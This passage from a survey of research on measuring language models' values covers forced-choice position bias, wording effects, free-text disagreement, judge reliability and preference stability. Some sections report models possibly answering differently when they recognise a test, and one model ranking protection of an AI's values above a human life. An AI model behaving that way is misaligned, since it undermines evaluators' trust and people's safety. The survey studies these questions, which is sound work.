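The researchers wrote all 18 dilemmas and decided which values they represented, without testing whether other people agreed. Eighteen benign trade-offs are a small sample of possible value conflicts, and four of the nine models came from one company. The results also depend on the model version. Claude Opus 5, a later model, locked on at most one English dilemma at any level of reasoning effort, though it locked on three in Korean under different settings. The study is good evidence that a counterbalanced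 average can conceal position lock, but it doesn't show how common the problem is.

### Changing the wording or the scenario

Changing the text around the options can change a model's answers, even when the options stay in place. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large on 180 opinion questions with four-point scales. They reversed the scale, so that 1 meant "not at all important" instead of "very important", or asked for the text of the answer instead of its number.

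Both changes affected the answers, and the shifts were often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation between 15 countries on a scale from 0 to 1. That is a problem for anyone using these questions to decide which country a model resembles. But the countries did not differ much, since 0.114 is only about a third of one step on a four-point scale. Khan and colleagues also did not compare the format effects in models with the effects of the same changes on people.

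In another test, the models rated pairs of job applicants' cover letters that expressed different cultural values. Asking for reasons before the rating changed the results significantly on three of six cultural dimensions, as did casting the model as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. An employer and a careers adviser could reasonably favour different letters, though Khan and colleagues call the change of role trivial. Offering a neutral answer can matter even more. GPT-4o favoured some nationalities' lives over others' on a four-point scale, but chose "no preference" every time on a five-point scale that included it.

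Gu and colleagues changed the scenario as well as the wording. They asked models 23 general questions, each paraphrased ten ways, and compared the answers with the models' choices in related scenarios. If a model endorsed a principle in 80% of the paraphrases but followed it in 50% of the scenarios, its deviation was 0.30. The average deviation was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. They left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because about 84% of its answers to the general questions were neutral, even though the questions called for a choice.

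These averages probably overstate how inconsistent the models are, because random variation also counts as deviation. A model that answered ten paraphrases and five scenarios by flipping a coin would have an average deviation of about 0.22, despite having no preference. Some scenarios also change what is at stake. GPT-4.1 endorsed sacrificing one life to save five. It also had a car swerve to hit one person instead of five, but not to hit two. Someone could consistently accept the first trade and reject the second.

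Other examples are harder to defend. The model chose the more attractive partner when it played Peter and the one with the higher income when it played Kate. The incomes, levels of attractiveness and order of the options were the same in both versions, so position bias can't explain the switch. When asked for its reasons, the model mentioned compatibility but not gender.

### What a test should report

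A forced-choice test of a language model should include at least these checks:

| Check | What to report | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Both orders | Results for each order, and the share of dilemmas where the letter stays the same | Position lock that looks like indifference |
| Several label sets | Results with letters, numbers and reordered labels | A preference for "A" itself |
| Paraphrases | The range of results across wordings with the same meaning | A preference that depends on one phrase |
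| Repeated samples | The number of answers per version and the uncertainty | Differences due to chance |
| Refusals | The refusal rate, with the original replies saved | Choices that a program invented from a refusal |

The last check caught an error in Won and colleagues' own data. Haiku refused or hedged in 26 of its 40 replies to one dilemma, but their software counted an "A" or "B" in the prose as a choice, which made the dilemma wrongly appear position-locked. A report should also name the model version, access method, language and reasoning setting, since each of these may change the answers.

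These checks need more answers than many tests collect. With 20 answers per order and a model near 50%, the 95% margin of error on the difference between orders is about 31 percentage points. Two orders, three label sets, five paraphrases and ten samples of each combination make 300 answers per dilemma, which reduces the margin to about 11 points if the answers are independent. Twelve ambulance dilemmas would need 3,600 answers. If the wordings give very different results, the researcher should add paraphrases before adding samples of each combination.

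## When a language model's free text disagrees with its choices

A language model can choose the same answer regardless of the order, labels and wording of the options, yet take the opposite position when it replies in its own words. There are three main possible causes. The model may detect from the listed options that it is being tested, and answer differently. Questionnaires also tend to ask about general principles, while free-text tasks tend to involve a particular case, so the two may measure different things. Or the model may take the same position in both formats, and the language model that judges the free text may score it incorrectly.

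### The Political Compass Test, with and without options

The Political Compass Test is an online questionnaire with 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents choose one of four answers to each, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The answers place them on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found 12 articles that had used the test on language models. Ten of them used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four answers.

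Röttger and colleagues first removed that pressure by giving ten models the propositions and the four answers without telling them that they had to choose. Four of the models never gave a valid answer, and even the most compliant, a small model from Mistral, gave an invalid answer about a quarter of the time. In a sample of 100 invalid answers, 95 emphasised that the model couldn't express an opinion and 63 argued both sides, but only 6 were refusals.

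The researchers then added pressure in steps. The most extreme prompt said that the questioner would lose their job and their grandmother would die unless the model picked an option. GPT-4 still almost never picked one, and the Llama 2 models stopped complying once the prompts included threats. The Mistral model complied every time. A study that keeps only valid answers therefore describes the models that comply with this kind of prompt.

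The researchers compared choices with free text for the two models that had given the most valid answers, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B. They asked these models to write blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts about each proposition, and to agree or disagree clearly. They used ten versions of the prompt for each format and compared the majority answers. GPT-3.5 switched from agreeing to disagreeing on 19 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral did so on 23. Neither model switched the other way on any proposition.

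Random variation would have produced switches in both directions. Acquiescence fits the pattern better, if the models were more inclined to agree when picking from a list than when writing an essay. Röttger and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which Jochen Hartmann and colleagues negated the propositions and GPT-3.5 looked substantially more centrist, an effect acquiescence would produce.

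This affects how to read their other result, that both models generally moved to the right and towards libertarianism in free text. If every reversal goes from agreement to disagreement, the direction of the shift depends on which propositions the model stops agreeing with. A model that simply disagrees more often will seem to move right on left-wing statements and towards libertarianism on authoritarian ones.

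These experiments date from January 2024, and both models are now obsolete. Mistral's free-text answers contradicted each other across prompt versions on 10 propositions and GPT-3.5's on 13, compared with 14 and 23 in the multiple-choice format. Röttger and colleagues concluded that researchers should make claims about how a model answers in a particular setting, rather than general claims about its values.

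Some later researchers kept the test but narrowed their claims. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) still forces a choice on all 62 propositions, but presents the results as positions on this test rather than as evidence of unconstrained political reasoning. It defends the test partly by citing David Rozado's finding that models lean in the same direction on a range of tests. That finding makes it less likely that the lean is a fluke of one questionnaire, but many questionnaires could give similar results and still fail to predict what a model writes.

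### Evidence that the formats agree

In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion than Röttger and colleagues had a few months earlier. They generated about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, such as euthanasia and women's rights, in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. They measured how much a model's support for a topic changed across paraphrases, related questions, translations, and multiple-choice and open-ended versions of a question. Models with at least 34 billion parameters were relatively consistent on all four measures. They were about as consistent as people, or more so, on paraphrases and related questions, the two measures for which the study had human data.

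Most models, however, were somewhat less consistent across related questions when they answered in free text. Two were 27% and 57% more consistent with multiple choice, while Llama 2 was 20% less consistent with it. Moore and colleagues had no human benchmark for the effect of changing the format, because they had difficulty finding people willing to write open-ended answers.

Model size may explain part of the disagreement with Röttger and colleagues, since Mistral 7B is much smaller than the models that Moore and colleagues found consistent. The choice of questions also matters. The chat models were much more consistent on uncontroversial topics, such as national parks, than on controversial ones, which the Political Compass Test is designed to cover.

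The two results may also conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured consistency differently. On the scale that Moore and colleagues used, a model that gives identical answers scores 0 and one that switches completely from support to opposition scores 0.46. A model that reversed itself completely on a third of questions and gave identical answers on the rest would average about 0.15, well below the 0.29 that people averaged across related questions. So a model could be "relatively consistent" on average and still reverse itself about as often as GPT-3.5 did on the Political Compass.

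*GYROval*, a 2026 test of cultural values, collects further results on forced choice and describes their direction as disputed. Two of these results can be reconciled, because both are what we would expect if forced choice hides real leanings. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that forced choices look nearly random once they are corrected for order and labels, and Kabir and colleagues found that cultural alignment effects grew stronger without a fixed list of answers.

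CDEval, an earlier test with two options per scenario, provides evidence on the other side. In spot checks, five of six free-text answers from GPT-4 favoured neither option. In that case, forcing a choice produced a leaning that the free text didn't have. Six answers are very few, but Röttger and colleagues' sample contains 63 similar two-sided answers.

The weakest agreement that *GYROval* reports comes from a project called STONIC. Its researchers ranked each model's values twice, once from a standard questionnaire and once from free-text responses to situations. The median correlation between the two rankings was 0.04 (n = 14). However, the questionnaire and the situations differed in content as well as format.

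### The same conflict in two formats

ConflictScope, which Andy Liu and colleagues presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, comes closer to changing only the format. It works in five steps:

1. The researcher supplies a list of values, and a language model writes scenarios in which two of them conflict.
2. The model under test reads each scenario and picks one of two actions, each of which favours one of the values.
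3. Another language model plays a user in the same scenario and writes a message, to which the model under test replies freely.
4. A judge decides which of the two actions the reply supports.
5. The results of many such conflicts give one ranking of the values for each format.

When models replied to a simulated user instead of making a forced choice, they favored protective values, such as harmlessness, less and personal values, such as the user's autonomy, more. Both formats involve a specific conflict, so this shift can't be explained by a difference between general principles and specific cases.

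The free-text version also drops the multiple-choice options, one of which spells out the cautious action, and has a simulated user ask the model for help instead of describing a situation to it. Developers train chatbots to help the person they are talking to, so the simulated user might explain more of the shift than the missing options do.

Free text also allows compromises. Suppose a user with an injured ankle asks for a marathon training plan. In a forced choice, the model can write the plan or decline. In free text, it can write a plan, warn about the ankle and suggest seeing a physiotherapist first. A judge who has to credit one value will probably credit autonomy, because the user got the plan. Many replies like this will shift the ranking towards autonomy, even if the model gives harm the same weight in both formats. Counting mixed replies separately would show how much of the shift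 they explain.

### Short answers, long answers and longer ones

Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, varied how long the models' answers were. They tested small models from five families (Llama 3, Gemma 2, Mistral, Qwen 2 and OLMo), each before and after *alignment*, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Most of the material came from DailyDilemmas, a set of 1,360 everyday dilemmas labelled with 301 values. In one, Emma must decide whether to disclose her health status publicly. Disclosing it is labelled with honesty and courage, and keeping it private with privacy and independence.

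The model gave short answers by picking one of the two actions. Nair and Wang scored the picks with TrueSkill, an algorithm designed to rate players in team games. All values start with the same rating, and the values behind each action form a team. If the model chooses disclosure, the ratings of honesty and courage go up and those of privacy and independence go down. Over many dilemmas, a value that is often on the winning side gets a high rating, whichever values accompany it.

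For long answers, the model wrote exactly 5, 10 or 20 arguments, with an instruction to begin with those that reflected the values it favoured most. GPT-4o then separated the arguments and assigned values to each from the same list of 301. A value's score depended on how early it first appeared:

score = −(position of the first argument with that value / number of arguments), averaged over the answers that include the value

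If privacy first appears in the fourth of five arguments, its score for that answer is −0.8.

Ratings from short answers correlated only weakly with scores from long ones, though alignment modestly strengthened the correlation. Long answers of different lengths correlated similarly weakly with each other overall. Answers with 10 and 20 arguments agreed better with each other than with 5-argument answers, particularly on everyday dilemmas.

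If two free-text formats can disagree about as much as free text and forced choice do, the weak correlation may come mostly from noise in the value scores rather than from listing options. Nair and Wang found that some models, especially OLMo, were inconsistent across repeated long answers to the same prompts, and that OLMo's short and long answers also matched poorly.

The scoring rule probably adds to the problem. It ignores answers in which a value never appears, so a value that comes first in one answer and is missing from a hundred others gets the best possible score. "Mind the Gap" had a similar weakness, because it left neutral answers out of its rankings. The effect should be largest with five arguments, where a model may never mention the side it rejects, which could explain why those answers differ from the others.

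In the long answers from most of the aligned models, arguments for less favoured values tended to be more specific. Qwen's choices put respect and trust well above avoiding conflict, but its arguments for avoiding conflict sometimes included counterarguments based on respect and trust, which made them longer and more detailed. A judge that treated detail as a sign of commitment could therefore get the model's priorities backwards.

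All of these models have fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to larger ones.

### From self-description to advice

In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues at Google (2026) tested whether a model's description of its own tendencies predicts the advice it gives. They started with 260 statements from psychological questionnaires about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. They dropped those that made no sense for an adviser, such as "I sweat when anxious", and reworded the other 155 as recommendations. For example, "When I am upset at someone, I try to put myself in his shoes" became a recommendation that people who are upset with someone should try to put themselves in that person's shoes.

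A language model turned each recommendation into 16 situational judgment tests, in which a user describes a problem with two possible courses of action. Three people checked every scenario, and all three approved 2,262 of them. Each of 25 models then answered every approved scenario 20 times in free text, and a judge matched each answer to one of the two actions or marked it as neutral. For the human comparison, ten people from a pool of 550 chose an action for each scenario, according to a shorter account of the same project, *Evaluating alignment of behavioral dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and Nezry, 2026).

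In one scenario, a user has five minutes to book a discounted trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All ten people said to wait, but xAI's Grok 4 recommended booking. When 80% to 90% of people agreed on an action, even the best models recommended the opposite in roughly 15% to 20% of cases. When people were evenly split, more than 91% of a model's 20 answers favoured the same action on average.

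The researchers compared the models' advice with their self-descriptions by having them rate, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the reworded statements. They used only scenarios in which fewer than 70% of people agreed, so that no answer was obviously right. All 25 models rated themselves below 4 on impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. Self-ratings also often failed to predict which models would give more impulsive, empathetic or assertive advice.

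The comparison with the midpoint is weaker evidence than it looks, because a 50% rate of impulsive advice isn't equivalent to a rating of 4. The rate depends on which scenarios the researchers include. They chose scenarios that divided people nearly evenly, so a model that recommends the impulsive action 55% of the time is about as impulsive as those people were. Someone could sincerely say that it's usually best to think before acting and still choose the impulsive action in half of these scenarios.

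This problem doesn't affect the finding that self-ratings rank the models incorrectly, because comparing ranks doesn't require a common midpoint. But if the models' self-ratings are all close together, their order will be partly noise, and even honest self-ratings would then predict little.

The free-text answers in this study were also more constrained than usual. Taubenfeld and colleagues told the models to commit to one course of action, and the users in their examples name both options ("Should I admit my fear to them or keep my composure"). This makes the answers easy to score, but the task resembles a forced choice with an explanation attached. The gap is therefore mainly between the models' ratings of general statements and their advice on particular cases.

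### Low sexism scores and gendered letters

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models established tests of sexism, racism and morality. They paired each test with a task that people might actually give a chatbot:

| Test | Task | Scored by |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent Sexism Inventory | Write reference letters for men and women | Counts of gender-stereotyped words |
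| Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale | Recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white users | Differences in the neighbourhoods' socioeconomic characteristics |
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire | Advise on moral dilemmas | A language-model judge |

The tests were moderately reliable. When the researchers reworded the items, most models were as consistent as a sample of 150 Americans. Changing a colon to a question mark at the end of the prompt left at least 75% of answers unchanged in most models. Reversing the order of the answer options changed many more answers. Only 19% of Qwen 2.5 7B's answers on the sexism test stayed the same, as did 28% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers on the racism test.

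The scores also correlated with one another roughly as they do in people. Models that scored higher on sexism tended to score higher on racism (0.47), and those that put more weight on authority tended to score higher on benevolent sexism, the belief that women are pure and need men's protection (0.43). On their own, these correlations gave some reason to trust the tests.

But the scores didn't predict behaviour in the tasks. The correlations were negative or weakly positive for all three tests. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score but wrote letters that praised women for being warm and generous, wording that can hurt a candidate for a managerial job. The analysis covered only 16 models, so the estimates are rough. An observed correlation of zero would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5.

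Unreliable tests can weaken a correlation, but random errors shouldn't make it negative. Model size might explain the negative correlations. Jung and colleagues noticed that larger models within a family tended to score lower on the racism test while recommending more unequal neighbourhoods. Larger models may be better at recognising prejudiced statements and may also have learned more about which neighbourhoods are rich, or whom people expect to live there. Size would then push the test score and the task score in opposite directions, even if neither affects the other.

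The housing task is especially useful for finding the cause of the gap because the models picked neighbourhoods from a fixed list of 20 per city instead of writing free text. The racism test therefore failed to predict another set of closed choices. The two differed in content. In the test, the models said whether they agreed with statements about Black people, while in the housing task they chose where one user should live, and the prompt mentioned race only in passing.

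The rankings of Contreras's 25 models on direct statements were unrelated to their rankings on four-option scenarios. Both formats were closed, so differences between general and concrete questions can produce large gaps even without free text or a judge.

### Whether the judge creates the gap

Random mistakes by language-model judges are unlikely to explain the larger gaps. Röttger and colleagues' judge matched human labels on 99 of 100 answers from Mistral and all 100 from GPT-3.5. A judge that accurate could not have mistaken agreement for disagreement on a third of the propositions. Taubenfeld and colleagues' judge also matched human labels on 100 of 100 answers, which puts its overall error rate below about 3% with 95% confidence. But that sample averaged only four answers per model, so the judge could still misread one particular model fairly often.

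Other judges had weaker checks or harder tasks. Moore and colleagues compared their judge only with other language models, and the median kappa was 0.7. Nair and Wang's judge had to pick from 301 values, some of which overlap, such as respect for boundaries and respect for personal space. If the judge picked one of these and the dataset labeled the same consideration with the other, the correlation between short and long answers would fall even if the model's priorities were the same in both.

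Scoring the text without a judge is a better way to rule out the judge as the source of the disagreement. Jung and colleagues did this with the reference letters by only counting words. Contreras scored answers from the same models using people, judges and simple text measures. The models' descriptions of their own verbosity had little relation to how many words they wrote (0.12). Their self-descriptions barely correlated with judges' ratings on average (0.13), or with people's. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, while people rated it far more guarded than average.

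The judges made the gap look smaller for one trait, responsiveness, meaning how well a model adapts to and engages with a request. Self-descriptions of this trait correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. The difference persisted after Contreras controlled for length, formatting and exclamation marks, but it was only just significant (p = 0.04), and he didn't correct for having tested several traits. Still, judges and the models they rate may share an idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like. If so, a researcher who checked a questionnaire only against a judge could conclude that it predicts behaviour when people's ratings would suggest otherwise.

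### Whether the options give the test away

Questionnaire items often name the trait they measure. *GYROval* describes the argument that such cues help a model recognise the trait and give the socially desirable answer. It cites evidence that answers about the same trait agree well with one another on questionnaires, but that responses to everyday queries agree less well. Jung and colleagues likewise suggest that a statement such as "Women are too easily offended" may trigger safety training that a request for a reference letter doesn't.

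This explanation predicts that answers will look better on the test than in ordinary use. That fits the models that had low sexism scores but wrote gendered letters, and those that had low impulsiveness ratings but gave impulsive advice. It also fits the ConflictScope results if models treat harmlessness as the answer a tester wants. It fits the Political Compass results less well. Models agreed with 19 or 23 more propositions when they had options to choose from, and agreeing with more propositions from across the political spectrum isn't an obvious way to make a good impression.

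Most of these results don't show that the *options* are the cue. The purpose of an item about women being easily offended is obvious whether the model answers with a number or an essay. And a list of options doesn't have to look like a test, because real users often ask chatbots to choose between two things.

Nair and Wang repeated the short dilemmas with the values behind each action written into the prompt, which made the purpose more obvious without changing the options. Models generally kept more of their original choices after alignment, except Llama 3 8B, and larger models tended to keep more than smaller ones. If recognising the value were enough to change an answer, answers should have changed here. However, a label such as "honesty" also gives the model a new reason to choose that action, so a changed answer wouldn't prove that the model had spotted a test.

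### Designs that separate the explanations

Most of the studies compare only two measurements, and some change the content and the format at the same time:

| Study | First measurement | Second measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Röttger and colleagues | General proposition, options | General proposition, free text |
| ConflictScope | Specific conflict, options | Specific conflict, free text |
| Gu and colleagues | General question, options | Specific scenario, options |
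| Taubenfeld and colleagues | General statement, rating scale | Specific scenario, free text |
| Jung and colleagues, letters | General statement, rating scale | Specific task, free text |

Suppose a model answers a general question with options, and 90% of its answers say that medics should stay with their first patient. In free text about the ambulance case, it stays with the robber only 50% of the time. To explain the 40-point gap, the researcher also needs to test the ambulance case with options. If the model then stays 55% of the time, 35 points of the gap come from moving to a specific case and 5 from removing the options. If it stays 85% of the time, 5 points come from the specific case and 35 from removing the options. Asking the general question in free text as well would show whether removing the options has the same effect on both questions.

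A researcher can check whether the model is reacting to being tested by varying whether the prompt looks like an exam separately from whether it lists options. A medic's message can mention both patients and ask which one to take, while an exam question can ask "What do you do?" without listing anything. If the exam wording changes the answers and the list doesn't, the disagreement doesn't come from the options.

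The judge's coding also needs to be checked. One way is to have the judge code replies whose position is already known, including some that take the robber and call a second ambulance. Another is to follow each free-text reply with a second message asking the model which listed option is closest to what it just wrote. If the model's letter differs from the judge's code, a person can read the reply and decide which is right. If they match, but the model picks a different letter when it answers without writing first, the judge's coding didn't cause the gap. The question must come after the reply, because a model told beforehand that it will have to pick a letter may write its reply to fit one.

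## How stable the measured attributes are in people and in language models

If continuing care is a lasting attribute, medics who score high on one set of dilemmas should also score high on a different set, and should score high again a month later. A test can meet one of these requirements and fail the other.

### Where the variation comes from

Suppose a group of medics answers several dilemmas on several days, and each answer gets a score for continuing care. The variation in those scores has seven possible sources:

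| Source of variation | Example |
|---|---|
| Respondents | Ruth stays with her first patient more often than Tom does |
| Probes | One dilemma makes nearly everyone stay |
| Occasions | Everyone stays more often in March than in June |
| Respondent × probe | Ruth stays with burn victims but not with robbers |
| Respondent × occasion | Ruth stays less often when she is tired |
| Probe × occasion | A robbery in the news changes everyone's answer to one dilemma |
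| Residual error | Everything else, including chance |

If all the medics answer the same dilemmas on the same days, three of these sources (probes, occasions and probe × occasion) raise or lower everyone's score equally, so they don't affect the ranking. With n probes and m occasions, the reliability of a medic's average score is

reliability = R / (R + RP/n + RO/m + E/(n × m))

where R is the variance between respondents, RP and RO are the variances of the respondent × probe and respondent × occasion interactions, and E is the residual variance. Adding probes shrinks RP and E but has no effect on RO.

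Two invented attributes could both have an R of 20. For the first, most of the other variation comes from how individual medics react to particular dilemmas (RP = 70, RO = 0, E = 10). For the second, much of it comes from how the medics feel that day (RP = 10, RO = 20, E = 50).

| Design | Depends on the dilemma | Depends on the day |
|---|---|---|
| 12 probes, one day | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| 48 probes, one day | 0.92 | 0.48 |
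| The same 12 probes on four days | 0.77 | 0.74 |

All the designs with 48 answers require about the same resources, but each attribute has only one that works. For the second attribute, even an unlimited number of probes on one day would not raise reliability above 0.50.

The usual statistics can miss both problems. For the second attribute, Cronbach's alpha computed from 12 probes on a single day would be 0.89, because tiredness affects all of a medic's answers that day in a similar way. For the first, a retest with the same 12 dilemmas would give a correlation of 0.97, because each medic's reactions to those dilemmas also repeat. To support a claim about new dilemmas on new days, the questioner has to vary both the dilemmas and the days.

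### Risk-taking and self-control in people

Psychologists and economists have studied the stability of risk-taking more thoroughly than that of most preferences. They measure risk-taking mainly with *propensity* questions about how willing people are to take risks, *frequency* questions about how often they do risky things such as drinking, and *behavioural* tasks in which they choose between lotteries or pump up a simulated balloon that may burst.

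In 2017, Renato Frey and colleagues compared 39 measures of all three kinds. *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms* reports that the average correlations were only 0.08 to 0.20 between measures of the same kind and 0.03 to 0.13 between measures of different kinds. But Frey's group extracted a general factor from the measures, and *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking* reports that people's scores on it were quite stable. The correlation was 0.85 among 109 people retested after six months, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.79 to 0.90.

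These results are compatible because combining many weak measures can produce a strong one. By the Spearman–Brown formula, 39 measures that correlate with one another at 0.10 have a combined reliability of 0.81. But the general factor accounted for 61% of the variance that the statistical model explained, and therefore less than 61% of the total variance. The model also needed seven narrower factors, including one just for choices between lotteries. Someone's general appetite for risk may therefore be stable and still be a poor predictor of which lottery they will pick.

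*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined data on 579,114 people from 57 samples, with 358 measures and 74,264 retest correlations. It used a model that separates measurement error from real change over time.

| Type of measure | Reliability (95% interval) | Lowest and highest domain |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity | 0.61 (0.52 to 0.70) | Occupational 0.52, recreational 0.66 |
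| Frequency | 0.60 (0.42 to 0.78) | Ethical 0.18, smoking 0.91 |
| Behavioural | 0.25 (0.17 to 0.34) | Insurance 0.21, investment 0.33 |

The behavioural tasks did worst even though most of them had many trials and most of the propensity and frequency measures were single questions. The high figure for smoking doesn't necessarily show a stable preference for risk, since people may keep smoking because they are addicted.

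Low reliability also limits how strongly the types of measure can correlate. With reliabilities of 0.61 and 0.25, a propensity question and a behavioural task can't be expected to correlate above √(0.61 × 0.25), or 0.39, even if they measure the same thing. If Frey's measures were about this reliable, an observed correlation of 0.13 would correspond to a true one of about 0.33. Measurement error would then account for some of the disagreement, but most of it seems to be real.

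Zeynep Enkavi and colleagues (2019) found a similar pattern for self-control. Scores from questionnaires were stable on retest, while scores from behavioural tasks generally weren't. They attributed the difference to task scores varying less from person to person.

None of this research directly compares forced choice with open-ended answers. Lottery tasks use forced choice, and propensity questions usually use ratings, which are also a closed format. The two differ in content, length and sometimes in whether money is at stake. Bagaïni and colleagues come closest to isolating format. They found that the type of response scale, such as ordinal or open-ended, accounted for only 0.5% of the differences between retest correlations, against 13.5% for the domain of risk. But an open-ended answer in these surveys can be as simple as the number of drinks someone had last week, so this is weak evidence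 about answers written in prose.

### Strong effects that rank people poorly

Well-established tasks can be bad at ranking people because experimenters favour tasks in which almost everyone shows the same effect, which leaves few differences between people to measure. Craig Hedge and colleagues (2018) called this the *reliability paradox*.

In the Stroop task, for example, people are slower to name the colour of the ink when the word spells a different colour. Here are two invented versions in which the average person slows down by the same amount:

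| | Similar people | Varied people |
|---|---|---|
| Average slowing | 60 ms | 60 ms |
| Standard deviation of true slowing | 10 ms | 40 ms |
| Standard deviation of measurement error | 20 ms | 20 ms |
| Average slowing ÷ total standard deviation | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| Reliability | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The effect in the first version is twice as large in standard deviations, so experimenters need fewer participants to detect it. But that version is nearly useless for finding out which people slow down more than others. Similarly, the fact that most people's prices for bets contradict their choices doesn't show that some people are persistently more prone to such reversals than others.

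### What retesting a model means

Researchers who retest a language model have to decide what counts as the same respondent, which is already clear when psychologists retest a person. For a hospital that buys a triage adviser, the respondent is one version of a model with one system prompt, and new conversations are the occasions. For a much broader claim about what "Claude" or "GPT" values, different system prompts and tasks also count as occasions, and the answers should be similar across them. A new version is usually best treated as a new respondent, unless the claim is about the whole product line.

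The choice matters because stability depends heavily on what changes between tests. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) had eight models choose between films and turned the choices into rankings:

| What changed | Correlation between film rankings |
|---|---|
| A repeated run | 0.83 to 0.93 |
| Reworded question about preference (four models) | 0.84 to 0.88 |
| Recommending films for a general audience | About 0.26 to 0.31 |

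The low figures in the last row don't necessarily mean that preferences are unstable, because what someone likes can differ from what they recommend to others. For example, a critic who loves slow, difficult films might not recommend them to everyone.

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between pairs of options while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. One set of questions was about countries, such as which of two has "better vibes" or a higher life expectancy. For Llama 3.3 70B, switching between tasks changed the choices significantly in 22 of 60 tests. Paraphrasing did so in 3 of 30, and changing the temperature in 8 of 150, about what chance alone would produce.

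Another set of questions covered 50 outcomes, including deaths averted, sums of money and threats to the AI itself. The overall rankings hardly changed between tasks (the average correlation was 0.96), but 60.8% of the outcomes moved significantly in at least one comparison between tasks. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a school essay, it ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing a single death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions when it wrote the video script, and for none in the other three conditions.

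In the variance formula, this is a respondent × occasion interaction, and asking more questions within one task won't remove it. Trhlik and colleagues point out that the "neutral" condition, which earlier studies relied on, was often an outlier rather than an average. They don't determine whether the models' preferences change or the models are predicting what a Reddit reader or a teacher wants to hear. The distinction may not matter for a safety test, because the resulting choices are the same.

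The interaction also affects comparisons between models. Trhlik and colleagues scored free-text writing by nine models for emotions and personality traits, then checked whether the models ranked in the same order on each trait in all five conditions. Agreement averaged 0.66, where 1 means identical rankings, and *GYROval* reports a range of 0.36 to 0.90 for individual traits. But the models' scores were very close, so small shifts could easily change their order.

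### Consistent answers from an assigned role

Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues (2025), in *MindShift*, gave language models the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a set of true-or-false statements that psychologists use to assess personality and mental illness. Most models had a Cronbach's alpha of around 0.8, similar to people's. The researchers took this as evidence that the scales work about as well for models as for people.

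But alpha depends on differences between respondents, and the respondents here appear to have been personas. Each model played 100 invented people, described by details such as their jobs and favourite bands. In some tests, the description also included a psychological tendency. A persona with a strong tendency towards depression, for example, had a negative view of its prospects and no illusions about success. A model that follows these descriptions will give gloomy answers throughout the depression scale for one persona and cheerful answers for another. This produces a high alpha even if the model has no lasting tendency of its own.

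A response style can have the same effect. Suppose half the respondents say "true" to 80% of statements and the other half to 40%, regardless of content. Answers to any two statements then correlate at 0.17, and a scale of 20 statements has an alpha of 0.80. If the test's designer reverses half of the statements, so that "false" counts towards the trait, alpha falls below zero.

The MMPI has built-in checks for careless and one-sided answering, which most personality tests given to models lack. Vasiliuk and colleagues used these checks to exclude Falcon-7B Instruct, which answered "true" 96% of the time. But the checks can't detect role-playing, because a model that plays a depressed person well gives consistent answers.

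The study also found that large models' scores moved in the expected direction for at least 95% of the strong and opposite descriptions. This is good evidence that the scores reflect what the prompt says about a persona. To find out whether a model has a stable profile without a persona, a researcher would need to compare several models across separate occasions without the descriptions.

### The case for coherent preferences

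The best-known argument that language models do have preferences of their own comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They presented each pair in both orders, then fitted a random utility model that gave each outcome an average value and a variance. The argument goes as follows:

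1. If a model had no underlying ranking and chose at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would produce circular preferences.
2. In the largest models, circular preferences occurred less than 1% of the time.
3. The fitted utilities predicted the models' choices, and did so more accurately for more capable models.
4. The largest models also gave the answer with the highest utility to more than 60% of open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire.
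5. So large models have coherent value systems that influence what they do.

The first three claims show that the choices follow some ranking, but not that the ranking reflects values. A respondent that always picked the outcome with the shorter description would never have circular preferences, and a utility function would fit its choices perfectly. The fourth claim is better evidence of values because it comes from a test with a different format, and the model has to come up with the answer.

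Mazeika and colleagues also calculated exchange rates from the utilities. They found that GPT-4o's choices implied it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, though they note that the model may deny this preference if asked directly. Trhlik and colleagues found that exchange rates depend on the task. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five conditions was 2.47 times the lowest. Sampling error inflates this ratio, so repeated runs within one condition would provide a useful baseline. A change of that size wouldn't reverse a ten-to-one preference, but Trhlik and colleagues didn't test GPT-4o.

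### Making an option better

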